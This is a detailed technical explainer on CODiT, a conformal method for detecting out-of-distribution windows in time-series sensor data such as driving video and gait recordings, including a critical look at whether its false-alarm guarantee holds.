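# CODiT: conformal out-of-distribution detection for time-series data

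## What problem does CODiT address?

CODiT (conformal out-of-distribution detection in time-series data) is a method for detecting stretches of sensor data that do not resemble the data used to train a machine-learning model. Its designers intended it for models that work inside physical systems, such as a self-driving car that steers from camera images or a medical device that analyses how a patient walks. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) described the method and derived a bound on its false-alarm rate.

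Ramneet Kaur, the first author of *CODiT*, was then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania. Her thesis advisors were Insup Lee, the last author, and Oleg Sokolsky, also an author. The preprint's other authors are Kaustubh Sridhar, also at Pennsylvania; Susmit Jha and Anirban Roy of the research institute SRI International; and Sangdon Park of Georgia Tech. They presented a short version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022 and posted the full preprint in July of that year. The conference version, with Yahan Yang as an eighth author, appeared in May 2023 at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical equipment). Kaur's thesis, *Screening Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Reliable AI Predictions* (2023), covers a wider group of detectors with bounded false alarm rates. A journal article by Kaur, Yang and colleagues,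 *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), extended CODiT to recordings of variable length.

### Why models fail on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a model until its outputs are accurate on a set of examples. Developers then estimate how well the model will do in use by measuring its error on new examples from the same source. This estimate applies only to inputs from the same probability distribution as the training data, which are called in-distribution. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Training does little to constrain the model's outputs on OOD inputs, and those outputs often give no sign that they may be unreliable. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) note in *iDECODe* that deep neural networks tend to give wrong answers with high confidence on OOD inputs.

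Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed how out-of-distribution inputs can cause a crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a separate controller, trained to stop 1 to 3 metres short of the obstacle, used the estimate to brake. They trained the distance network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. Its average error was 0.54 metres on the training images and 0.56 metres on test images. In one run the rain setting rose past 20, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle in front. The simulated rain changed only the images and not the car's physics, so the collision came from the distance estimate.

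*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in a network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images. The network steered accurately on scenes like those in its training set, but in heavier rain it steered erratically and the car crashed into a side wall. A detector that flagged the rain in time would have let the system switch to another controller, such as one that uses radar or lidar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) still describes the vulnerability of deep networks to OOD inputs as well known.

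### Shifts that single frames do not show

Heavy rain is visible in any one image. Other shifts are not, and they are the reason for CODiT.

A trace is one continuous recording of sensor datapoints, such as the video frames from a single drive or the stride times from one person's walk. CODiT examines a trace in windows and labels each window as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). The window X(t, w) consists of the w consecutive datapoints x(t), x(t+1), …, x(t+w−1). In the main driving experiments, w is 16 frames. The distribution is over whole sequences, so a window can be OOD even if every frame in it is ordinary.

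The simplest case is a stuck camera that keeps sending the same image, which Kaur and colleagues call a replay. They made replay data from 27 normal simulated drives by picking a random frame in each and repeating it for the rest of the drive. Each frame is a normal picture of a road in clear weather, but the sequence is abnormal, and a controller that relies on it acts on an outdated view of the road.

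The paper's other driving example uses real footage of cars drifting (sliding because of slippery ground or loss of control). You can't tell from a single frame whether a car is drifting, because drifting is defined by how the car moves from one frame to the next.

Kaur and colleagues call such windows temporal OOD. They define them as windows from outside the training distribution that would pass for in-distribution if the time-dependency among their datapoints were removed, for instance by randomly shuffling the frames. This definition fits the drifting car better than the stuck camera, because shuffling sixteen copies of one image changes nothing, and the window remains odd for a moving car. Their looser description, that temporal OOD windows are hard to detect from individual datapoints, covers both cases. A third example is the gait of patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's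 disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is temporal OOD when the training data come from healthy people, because it takes a sequence of strides to tell a patient from a healthy person.

Non-temporal OOD windows can be recognized as OOD from individual datapoints. Windows from drives in rain, fog or snow are examples if all the training drives took place in clear weather.

### Conformal anomaly detection

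A detector needs a score for how unusual an input is and a threshold above which to raise an alarm. A threshold on raw scores is hard to choose without knowing what scores normal inputs produce. Conformal anomaly detection replaces the raw score with its rank among the scores of normal inputs. CODiT uses the inductive form of this method, which Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed to avoid recomputing every score whenever a new input arrives.

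The procedure starts by splitting the training data into a proper training set and a calibration set of N datapoints. From the proper training set one builds a non-conformity measure, a function that returns a higher score the less an input resembles the training data. One then computes the scores of all N calibration datapoints and stores them. When a new input arrives, one computes its score with the same function and counts the calibration scores that are at least as high. The conformal p-value is

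p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's + 1) / (N + 1).

A small p means that few calibration datapoints looked as unusual as the new input. The detector reports an anomaly if p is below a threshold ε chosen in advance. For example, if only two of 99 calibration datapoints score at least as high as the input, then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, and the detector reports an anomaly at ε = 0.05. An input with a median score gets a p-value of about 0.5.

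The threshold ε also limits the false alarm rate, and the argument for this is short. Suppose that the new input and the calibration datapoints are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are separate draws from one distribution. The same fixed function scores all of them, so the N + 1 scores are IID too. Nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, and it is equally likely to occupy any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. If no scores tie and the new score is the k-th highest, then p = k/(N + 1). Hence p takes each of the values 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1), …, 1 with probability 1/(N + 1). Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, at most ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋ of these values lie below ε, which gives

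Pr(p < ε) ≤ ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋ / (N + 1) ≤ ε.

In the example with 99 calibration datapoints, the possible values of p below 0.05 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the chance of a false alarm is 4%. The bound still holds when scores tie, because the formula treats an equal score the same as a higher one. A tie can therefore only raise p and make an alarm less likely.

The "+ 1" includes the new input in its own ranking. Cai and Koutsoukos, and Ramakrishna and colleagues, omit the "+ 1" and divide by N. An in-distribution input that scores higher than every calibration datapoint then gets p = 0 and triggers an alarm at any threshold. This happens with probability 1/(N + 1). Both teams had about 2,000 calibration images, so the false alarm rate can exceed ε by less than 0.05 percentage points. The omission would matter with only a dozen or so calibration datapoints.

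The bound holds for any non-conformity measure. A measure that returned random numbers would flag at most a share ε of in-distribution inputs, but it would flag OOD inputs no more often. A conformal detector therefore catches real shifts only when its measure gives them high scores. Cai and Koutsoukos list three possible explanations for a low p-value: the input may be OOD, it may be a rare example from the training distribution, or the training examples may not have been IID. The last is a serious possibility for time-series data such as video, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical and therefore far from independent.

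### Detectors available in 2022

Several detectors for time-series data already existed when Kaur and colleagues began their comparison. Cai and Koutsoukos built theirs on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. A VAE trained on normal images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction can serve as a non-conformity score. For each frame the method generates several reconstructions, ten in the braking example, and computes a p-value for each. It combines the p-values into a quantity called a martingale,

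M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ s·pᵢ^(s−1) ds,

which becomes large when many of the p-values are small. A running sum over successive frames then triggers the alarm if the martingale stays high. The pooling is there because single frames are noisy. In one normal drive a speed limit sign, which the VAE reconstructed poorly, was enough to push the p-values down for a moment.

The same paper contains a faster variant that scores each frame with a different network and computes the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that the result does not depend on the order of the frames. This is because M contains a product, and reordering the factors does not change a product.

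Ramakrishna and colleagues used a β-VAE, a variant of the VAE whose training encourages different latent variables to respond to different features of the scene, such as rain or brightness. They score each image by how much the distributions of the most informative latent variables differ from a standard normal distribution, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their CARLA experiments, they kept 5 of the 30 latent variables and computed the martingale over the last 20 images. Unlike CODiT, the method can identify the feature that probably caused an alarm. It also includes a separate test for sudden changes, but this test tracks a moving average of the same per-image score. A frozen image produces a constant score, so the test has no change to detect.

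Both methods combine evidence over time, but each piece of evidence concerns a single frame. A series of individually normal frames therefore scores as normal even if the camera is stuck, and both methods did poorly when Kaur and colleagues tested them on replay data. Kaur and colleagues say both methods have guarantees on false detection because they use conformal p-values. This seems a little generous, because the bound applies to an individual p-value, whereas the alarm depends on a threshold for the martingale or the running sum, which both teams leave to empirical tuning.

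Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, had already objected that these methods treat video frames as time-independent datapoints. In rain, for example, such a detector reacts to the unfamiliar texture of the image but ignores the movement of the drops. It can also flag a new background that poses no danger. Their own detector uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between consecutive frames. It computes six flow fields from seven frames, passes the horizontal and vertical motion through separate encoders, and adds up the divergences of the resulting latent variables from their expected distribution. Because the score depends directly on motion, the detector can respond to events such as a car suddenly cutting into the lane.

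According to Kaur and colleagues, the optical-flow method was then the only OOD detector for time-series data that accounted for the relation between datapoints. But optical flow exists only for images, so the method could not be used with gait sensors or most other instruments. It also had no conformal calibration, and so no bound on false alarms.

The remaining ingredient came from iDECODe, an earlier method from the same group that detects single OOD datapoints such as images or audio clips. Kaur, Jha, Lee and others published it at the AAAI conference in 2022. One version rotates an image by a random amount and uses a network trained on in-distribution images to predict the rotation. The network is likely to do worse on unfamiliar images, so its prediction error works as a non-conformity score. Because the network may still predict one rotation of an unfamiliar image accurately by luck,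 iDECODe adds up the errors from several random transformations and computes one conformal p-value from the sum.

iDECODe does not carry over directly to video. It offers no rule for turning verdicts on sixteen frames into a verdict on the window, and treating neighbouring frames as separate datapoints would break the IID condition. CODiT keeps the idea of predicting a transformation but applies it to the window as a whole, with transformations that act along the time axis, such as playing the frames backwards. It also computes several p-values for each window and combines them by Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent tests.

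## How does CODiT decide that a window is out of distribution?

CODiT scores a window by altering it along its time axis and testing whether a neural network can identify the alteration. Kaur and colleagues train the network only on normal windows and, as in iDECODe, treat a large error as a sign that the input differs from the training data.

### Temporal equivariance

The idea behind the score is temporal equivariance. A function f is equivariant with respect to a transformation g if transforming the input changes the output in a predictable way:

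f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)) for every input x.

Here g acts on the input and g′ is the matching change to the output. For example, if f returns the horizontal position of a car in an image and g shifts the image 10 pixels to the right, then g′ adds 10 to the output. If g′ leaves the output unchanged, f is invariant to g. A cat classifier should be invariant to tilt, because tilting an image doesn't change whether it shows a cat.

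In temporal equivariance, x is a window and g acts along its time axis. If f measures a car's forward velocity, playing the window at double speed doubles the output, and playing it backwards changes the sign. Kaur and colleagues take the term from *Time-Equivariant Contrastive Video Representation Learning* (Jenni and Jin, 2021). Jenni and Jin wanted networks to represent movement in video as well as appearance, and they warn that training a network to be invariant to changes in time could make it insensitive to movement.

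They also describe two conditions under which ordinary classification is enough to teach equivariance: the list of transformations must be finite, and each one must be recognizable from the transformed clip alone. One can then train a network to name the transformation, as CODiT does. In iDECODe, Kaur and colleagues explain how such a network fits the equation. The correct output for a reversed window is "reverse" whatever the window contains, so g′ replaces any output with that label. This is a limited form of equivariance, since the ideal output contains no information about the scene.

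### The transformation-prediction score

For video, CODiT uses five transformations. Applied to a window with frames 1 to 8, they give:

- **Identity:** 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
- **Double speed:** 1 3 5 7, keeping every second frame
- **Shuffle:** a random order, such as 5 2 8 1 7 3 6 4
- **Reverse:** 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1
- **Periodic:** 1 2 3 4 8 7 6 5, with the second half reversed

In *Video Representation Learning by Recognizing Temporal Transformations*, Jenni, Meishvili and Favaro (2020) used similar tasks to train networks to recognize human actions. They point out that the original and transformed clips contain similar frames, so a network can tell them apart only by how the frames follow one another. This also makes CODiT's task suitable for detecting temporal OOD windows.

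Kaur and colleagues adapt their training procedure from *AVT* (2019), by Guo-Jun Qi and colleagues, which trains a variational autoencoder on transformed images. The autoencoder recovers the transformation from the latent variables, instead of rebuilding its input as an ordinary autoencoder does. CODiT replaces single images with windows and geometric transformations with temporal ones. The video network uses the R3D architecture, whose convolutional filters span time as well as the height and width of the image.

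CODiT's score measures only the error in identifying the transformation. CODiT never compares a window with a reconstructed copy, though the name "autoencoder" has caused some confusion about this. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, calls CODiT one of the first OOD detectors to take account of time but wrongly describes its scores as reconstruction-based.

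That error is the cross-entropy loss. The network assigns a probability to each of the five transformations, and the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct one. If q is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the network spreads its probability evenly, q is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.61. If it makes a confident mistake and q is 0.01, the loss is about 4.61.

Detecting anomalies with a classifier that identifies transformations predates CODiT. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a classifier to distinguish dozens of geometric transformations of normal images. They reasoned that the classifier must learn the images' salient geometric features, some of which are likely to be specific to the normal class. Their detector applies every transformation to a new image and combines the classifier's responses into a score.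 They left open how to choose a threshold for that score, and conformal calibration provides one.

The evidence that the network does worse on OOD windows is empirical, and no theorem guarantees it. Kaur and colleagues found much higher losses on footage of drifting cars than on normal test windows for all five transformations.

A stuck camera produces a window of identical images, which all five transformations leave unchanged. The network therefore gets the same input and returns the same five probabilities each time, so its average loss over the five is at least ln 5 ≈ 1.61, however good the network is. Normal windows will usually score far lower if the network has learned its task. A car waiting at a red light is an exception, because its camera also sends nearly identical images. If the calibration traces contain many such stops, they will also produce high scores, and a stuck camera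 will stand out less.

Gait recordings need different transformations. Kaur and colleagues use a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes and keeps rapid ones, and two mixed filters. The "high-low" filter applies a high-pass filter to the first half of the features and a low-pass filter to the second half, and the "low-high" filter does the opposite. With identity, this makes four classes. The network is based on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Reversal might work poorly for gait, since a healthy person's stride times may look much the same backwards. A transformation is useful only if the network can learn to recognize it on normal data. Otherwise the calibration scores are also high, and the scores of OOD windows do not stand out.

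### Algorithm 1

Most of the preparation happens before the detector is deployed. N is the number of calibration traces, and n is the number of tests per window.

1. Pick one window at random from each calibration trace.
2. Draw a random transformation for each of these windows, apply it, run the network and store the loss. This gives one calibration set of N scores.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are n calibration sets.

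Taking only one window per trace keeps the scores within a set independent, because windows from the same drive resemble each other.

When a new window arrives, CODiT does the following for k = 1, …, n:

1. Draw a transformation at random. In the experiments each is equally likely.
2. Apply it to the window and run the network on the result.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Compute the conformal p-value pₖ of this loss against the k-th calibration set.

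It then combines p₁, …, pₙ by Fisher's method and reports the window as OOD if the result is below ε.

CODiT draws the transformation for the new window independently of those for the calibration windows, so it may compare the loss on a reversed window with losses on shuffled or unaltered ones. The ranking argument behind the p-value still holds, since the new window and the calibration windows go through the same random procedure, but comparing losses across different transformations adds noise. If reversal is harder to recognize than shuffling, a normal window will tend to get a smaller p-value when CODiT draws reversal for it.

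As in iDECODe, using several transformations makes detection depend less on chance. Suppose the network labels every stuck-camera window "identity" with near certainty. A single test will miss the fault whenever it draws the identity transformation, which happens one time in five. The chance that five tests all draw identity is 1 in 3,125.

### Combining the p-values

Multiplying p-values does not give a valid p-value. Three unremarkable values of 0.5 have a product of 0.125, and twenty of them have a product of about one in a million. Fisher's method corrects for the number of tests. If t is the product of the n p-values, then

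Fisher value = t · Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, with i running from 0 to n − 1.

This is the probability that n independent numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a product of t or less. The formula follows from the fact that −ln p has an exponential distribution with mean 1 when p is uniform. The sum of n such terms has a gamma distribution, and the probability that the sum is at least s is e^(−s) · Σ sⁱ/i!. Substituting s = −ln t gives the Fisher value. For n = 1 it is just the p-value, and for three p-values of 0.5 it is about 0.66. (The preprint prints the corresponding chi-square inequality the wrong way round, but the formula in the algorithm is correct.)

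To illustrate (this is not a result from the paper), suppose there are 13 calibration traces, as in the simulated driving experiments. Even if the new window scores higher than every calibration window, its p-value is (0 + 1)/(13 + 1) = 1/14 ≈ 0.071, so a single test can never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05.

Now run three tests. In two of them the new window outscores all 13 calibration windows, and in the other, two calibration windows score at least as high. The p-values are 1/14, 1/14 and 3/14. Their product is t = 3/2744 ≈ 0.00109, and −ln t ≈ 6.82, so

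Fisher value ≈ 0.00109 × (1 + 6.82 + 6.82²/2) ≈ 0.034.

CODiT raises an alarm. If the p-values are instead 1/14, 2/14 and 3/14, the Fisher value is about 0.057 and CODiT raises no alarm. With so few calibration traces, one extra calibration score above the new window's score can change the result.

Weak evidence can also add up. Three p-values of 3/14 ≈ 0.21 give a Fisher value of about 0.16, but twenty give about 0.016. This calculation requires the p-values to be independent, and they may not be when all the calibration sets come from the same 13 traces.

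The example also shows an advantage over iDECODe, which computes a single p-value from the summed errors. With 13 calibration traces, that p-value can't be below 1/14, however many transformations are used. Combining n separate p-values removes this limit. The gait experiments have only five calibration recordings, so no individual p-value can be below 1/6. Getting a Fisher value below 0.05 then takes at least six tests, even if every p-value is 1/6. Kaur and colleagues use 100 tests there and 20 in the main driving experiments.

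The "+ 1" in the conformal p-value matters more because CODiT multiplies the p-values. Without it, a single p-value of zero would make the product zero, and CODiT would raise an alarm regardless of the other p-values.

### Evidence for the design

Kaur and colleagues tested the choice of transformations by training networks on different sets of them, using the drifting-car data and n = 5. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD window as more abnormal than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

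| Transformations, in addition to identity | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Double speed, shuffle | 84.78 |
| Reverse, shuffle | 85.47 |
| Double speed, reverse | 87.67 |
| Double speed, shuffle, periodic | 88.08 |
| Double speed, shuffle, reverse | 88.76 |
| Double speed, reverse, periodic | 89.56 |
| Double speed, shuffle, reverse, periodic | 90.78 |

Every larger set of transformations did better than every smaller one. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise, but the rise from 84.78–87.67% with three transformations to 90.78% with five is less likely to be.

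Among sets of equal size, the one without shuffling did best. This may be because, as Jenni and colleagues suggest, a few neighbouring frames are often enough to reveal a shuffled clip, whereas telling backward from forward playback may require many. A network could therefore learn to spot shuffling without learning much about how cars normally move, and it might still spot shuffling when a car drifts. In their work on human actions, adding shuffling to a speed-recognition task led to 33.2% accuracy on the HMDB51 video collection, against 36.1% for adding periodic playback. Shuffling still seems worth including in CODiT, since adding it to the best set of four raised AUROC by 1.2 points.

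Kaur and colleagues also varied the number of tests, n, for three networks, trained with three, four and five transformations respectively. For all three, both AUROC and the share of OOD windows detected at a fixed pass rate for normal windows rose with n.

### Running time

Each additional test requires another pass through the network. Kaur and colleagues measured about 0.003 seconds per score, and the total time grows linearly with n, so twenty tests run one after another would take about 0.06 seconds per window. A 30-frame-per-second camera records roughly two frames in that time. The tests do not depend on each other's results, so suitable hardware could run them in parallel. Comparing each score with the calibration scores adds little time when only a dozen or so are stored.

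A larger set of transformations does not slow the detector, because each test uses only one of them. Kaur and colleagues therefore recommend using every temporal transformation that suits the application. They describe the choice of n as a trade-off between speed and detection performance.

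## How far does the bound on false alarms hold?

Kaur and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that if a single window comes from the training distribution, CODiT reports it as OOD with probability at most ε. Their proof requires the window's n p-values to be independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The proof has four steps.

1. If the N calibration traces are independent, so are the windows in each calibration set, and a new in-distribution window is one more draw from the same distribution.
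2. All N + 1 windows go through the same random procedure and the same network, so their scores are IID. By the ranking argument for a single conformal test, each p-value is uniform over its N + 1 possible values.
3. CODiT draws the n transformations independently, and it also draws the n calibration sets independently from the traces. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the n p-values are independent.
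4. Fisher's method turns n independent, uniform p-values into one uniform number, which falls below ε with probability at most ε.

The theorem limits only false alarms, and no part of the proof bounds the chance of missing an OOD window.

The bound is also an average over random draws of the calibration data. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee would cover a sequence of windows only if each window had its own independent calibration set. That would be too slow for real-time use, so CODiT reuses n fixed sets. They expect the average false detection rate with reused sets to match or even exceed ε.

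The false alarm rate can depend heavily on the particular calibration set. In an example that is not from the paper, a single test uses 13 calibration traces and ε = 0.1, so it raises an alarm only if the new window scores higher than all 13 calibration windows. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, this happens for 1 in 14 normal windows, or 7.1%. But a developer has only one calibration set, so the false alarm rate is the share of normal windows that score above its highest score. That rate exceeds 10% if all 13 calibration scores fall in the lower 90% of normal scores, which has probability 0.9¹³ ≈ 25%. It exceeds 20% with probability 0.8¹³ ≈ 5%.

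Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general formula, which they credit to earlier work. For a fixed calibration set and continuous scores, the false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, N + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (N + 1)ε rounded down. At a threshold of 0.1, they note a non-negligible chance that the rate exceeds 0.15 with 100 calibration points, whereas a rate above 0.12 is very unlikely with 1,600. CODiT's use of n calibration sets doesn't solve this problem, because every set comes from the same traces and will be unrepresentative if those traces are.

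Even if the bound holds for each window, a drive can still produce many false alarms. If a 30-frame-per-second camera supplies a new window at every frame, CODiT checks 1,800 windows a minute, and a 5% false alarm rate would mean an average of 90 false alarms a minute. They would tend to come in bursts because neighbouring windows share most of their frames.

### Are the p-values independent?

All n p-values are computed from the same window. If the car is creeping through heavy traffic on a normal drive, consecutive frames differ very little, and the network may struggle to recognize any of the transformations. The losses will then tend to be high whichever transformations CODiT draws, so the p-values will tend to be small together. A window with plenty of clear motion will tend to get large p-values. The p-values share this dependence on the window even though CODiT draws the transformations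 independently.

The calibration traces are a second link between the n tests. If the network's errors on these traces happen to be unusually small, the calibration scores are low in all n sets, and a typical normal window gets small p-values in all n tests.

The p-values are therefore independent only conditional on the window and the calibration traces, but Fisher's method needs them to be independent unconditionally. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, point out that Fisher assumed independence, which in practice means that the p-values come from independent test statistics.

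The size of the error is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where all n p-values are identical. (This calculation and the figures in the table below are original to this reference, not results from the paper.) At ε = 0.05, Fisher's method raises an alarm when −2 Σ ln pₖ exceeds χ², the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If every pₖ equals the same continuous uniform number p, the sum is −2n ln p, and the condition becomes

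p < exp(−χ²/2n).

Because p is uniform, the right-hand side is also the false alarm rate. The rate is about 16% for n = 5 (χ² = 18.31) and about 25% for n = 20 (χ² = 55.76).

This case is a theoretical extreme. CODiT's p-values can't all be identical, because the transformations and calibration windows vary, but weaker dependence can also matter. If ρ is the correlation between −ln p for any two tests of the same window, the variance of Fisher's sum is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what the method assumes. The middle column below comes from rescaling the chi-square distribution to match this variance, which is a common approximation.

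| Tests per window (n) | Independent p-values | ρ = 0.1 | Identical p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | about 7% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | about 15% | 25% |
| 100 | 5% | about 27% | 31% |

The error grows with n, so adding tests improves detection but also makes the guarantee more sensitive to small correlations. The preprint doesn't report the correlation between p-values, though it would be easy to estimate from normal test drives.

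Bates and colleagues prove a related failure. They consider a batch of different test points, all compared with one calibration set, and use Fisher's method to test whether the batch contains any outliers. The correlation between any two of the p-values is only 1/(N + 2), but it accumulates over many test points. If there are γ times as many test points as calibration points, and both numbers are large, a nominal 5% error rate becomes

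Pr(Z > 1.645/√(1 + γ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For γ = 3 this is 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. Those figures are averages over calibration sets. For γ = 3, the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets have error rates above roughly 72%.

These percentages do not apply to CODiT, which tests one window n times and draws a separate calibration set for each test. In Bates and colleagues' setting, the p-values are dependent only because they share a calibration set. The strength of that dependence is known in advance, so they can derive a corrected version of Fisher's test. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, also treat such p-values as dependent and cite the corrected test. The same correction would not work for CODiT, because the strength of the dependence also varies with the network and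 the driving data.

### Measured false detection rates

Kaur and colleagues measured false detections on the drifting-car data, using five tests per window and values of ε from 0.05 to 0.50. In one experiment they followed the theorem's procedure, calibrating on one random window from each of 14 traces, and tested on 34 other normal traces. The false detection rate was below ε at every setting, usually by a wide margin, for networks trained with three, four and five transformations.

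They attribute the low rates to the small calibration set. With 14 calibration windows, p can only be a multiple of 1/15, and it behaves like a continuous uniform number rounded up to the next fifteenth. Rounding up increases the product of the p-values and therefore the Fisher value. Even if the five p-values were fully independent, only about 0.5% of normal windows would get a Fisher value below 0.05 (again an original calculation).

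Substantial dependence could therefore go unnoticed. For example, it could raise the false detection rate from 0.5% to 3%, which would still be below ε = 0.05. The experiment is evidence against near-complete dependence, because five identical p-values would trigger an alarm whenever they equalled 1/15 or 2/15, giving a false detection rate of about 13%.

To get finer p-values, Kaur and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 862 calibration windows. They randomly chose 34 of the 48 normal traces for calibration, used every sliding window from them, and tested on the other 14. Over five splits, the average false detection rate tracked ε closely. With this many calibration scores, rounding has almost no effect, so near-identical p-values would have produced a rate of roughly 16% at ε = 0.05. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that dependence was not severe on these data with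 n = 5.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the larger calibration set breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Its 862 windows come from only 34 drives, about 25 from each, and overlapping windows from one drive are far from independent. The experiment also used five tests per window, whereas the main driving experiments used 20 and the gait experiments 100. A correlation of 0.1 would raise a 5% false alarm rate to about 15% with 20 tests, but to only about 7% with five, and that smaller increase would be easy to miss in five splits with 14 test traces each. Repeating the experiment with n = 20 would be a much stricter check.

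Kaur and colleagues also compared CODiT with two earlier conformal detectors on simulated drives. Each of five trials used 27 normal traces (about 2,800 windows) for calibration and 13 for testing. CODiT's average false detection rate was again close to ε. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector always averaged far below ε, which is conservative but doesn't violate the bound. The false detection rate of Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector varied much more between trials than CODiT's, and the spread widened as ε increased.

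### From windows to whole traces

In their 2024 journal article, Kaur and colleagues judge a whole trace by computing a Fisher value for each sliding window and combining these values with a merging function. A merging function turns several p-values into a single valid p-value, no matter how they depend on each other. This is essential because neighbouring 16-frame windows share 15 frames.

The article names the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and Bonferroni method as suitable rules. It reports results for four merging functions on driving and gait data and compares their false alarm guarantees on the driving data.

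None of the three means is a valid p-value by itself. Two p-values are enough to show this for the arithmetic mean. With probability ε, let p₁ be uniform between 0 and ε and let p₂ = ε − p₁. Otherwise, let both be uniform between ε and 1. Each p-value is then uniform overall, but their mean is at most ε/2 with probability ε, twice what a valid p-value allows. Doubling the mean corrects this, and Vovk and Wang cite an older proof that a factor of 2 is enough for any number of p-values. They also give factors for the other rules. For K windows, these are:

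| Rule | Correction | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | × 2 | 0.90 | **0.02** |
| Geometric mean | × e ≈ 2.72 | 0.58 | **0.027** |
| Harmonic mean | × e ln K, for K > 2 | **0.012** | 0.13 |
| Bonferroni (smallest value) | × K | **0.01** | 1 |

Both examples are illustrative and use K = 100, and bold marks an alarm at ε = 0.05. In example A, ten windows have a Fisher value of 0.0001 and the other 90 have 0.5, as might happen if a car drifts briefly during a normal drive. In example B, all 100 windows have a Fisher value of 0.01. The harmonic mean and Bonferroni rules detect the brief, strong anomaly but miss the long, mild one, and the other two rules do the opposite. Vovk and Wang calculate a smaller exact factor for the harmonic mean, about 7.5 instead of 12.5 for K = 100, but using it would not change the result in either example.

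In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) compute a separate p-value for each frame in a window by comparing it with stored examples from the training data. They combine these p-values with the harmonic mean because neighbouring frames are often correlated, and say that this preserves the false detection guarantee without independence. That claim is too strong for the plain harmonic mean. According to *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024), it can need a correction even when the p-values are independent.

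A merging function solves the problem of overlapping windows only if each window's Fisher value is a valid p-value. If dependence among the n tests makes the Fisher values too small, the combined value can be too small as well. The abstracts of the 2024 article and Kaur and colleagues' 2023 conference version both describe CODiT's predictions as independent.

### The cost of a valid rule within a window

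CODiT could combine the n p-values for one window with a merging function, such as twice their arithmetic mean, instead of Fisher's method. The bound would then hold under any dependence between the p-values, but CODiT would need many more calibration traces. With N traces, no p-value can be below 1/(N + 1), so twice the arithmetic mean can't be below 2/(N + 1). At least 40 traces are needed for it to fall below 0.05. The geometric mean rule needs at least 54, and the Bonferroni rule with 20 tests needs at least 400. Kaur and colleagues had at most 14 in their detection experiments. With the 13 traces of the simulated drives, twice the arithmetic mean is never below 0.14, so CODiT would never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05.

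A better merging function can't remove this limit entirely. Any rule that is valid under every form of dependence must also be valid when all the p-values are identical. The n tests then contain no more information than one, so the rule can't return less than 1/(N + 1). Fisher's method can go below this limit only because it assumes the tests are independent. CODiT therefore relies on this independence assumption, which is in doubt, to raise alarms at ε = 0.05 with 13 traces.

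The order of CODiT's n tests carries no information, so their p-values are exchangeable, and some rules for combining them use this. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists one that averages the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, then doubles the smallest of these averages. The result is never larger than twice the ordinary mean and is often smaller, so the rule can detect more, though it still needs at least 40 traces.

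Vovk and Wang's result for the geometric mean also limits the false alarm rate of Fisher's method, because the Fisher value depends only on the geometric mean of the p-values. With 20 tests, the Fisher value falls below 0.05 when that mean is below about 0.25. Multiplying this threshold by e gives an upper bound of about 67% on the false alarm rate, however the p-values depend on each other, compared with a rate of 25% when they are identical. For five tests the bound is about 44%. Both bounds are far too high to serve as a safety guarantee.

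Other designs avoid the independence assumption. iDECODe computes only one p-value per input, so it doesn't matter whether the errors from its transformations are correlated. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* describes a procedure that combines several conformal p-values for one input and guarantees a limit on false OOD reports.

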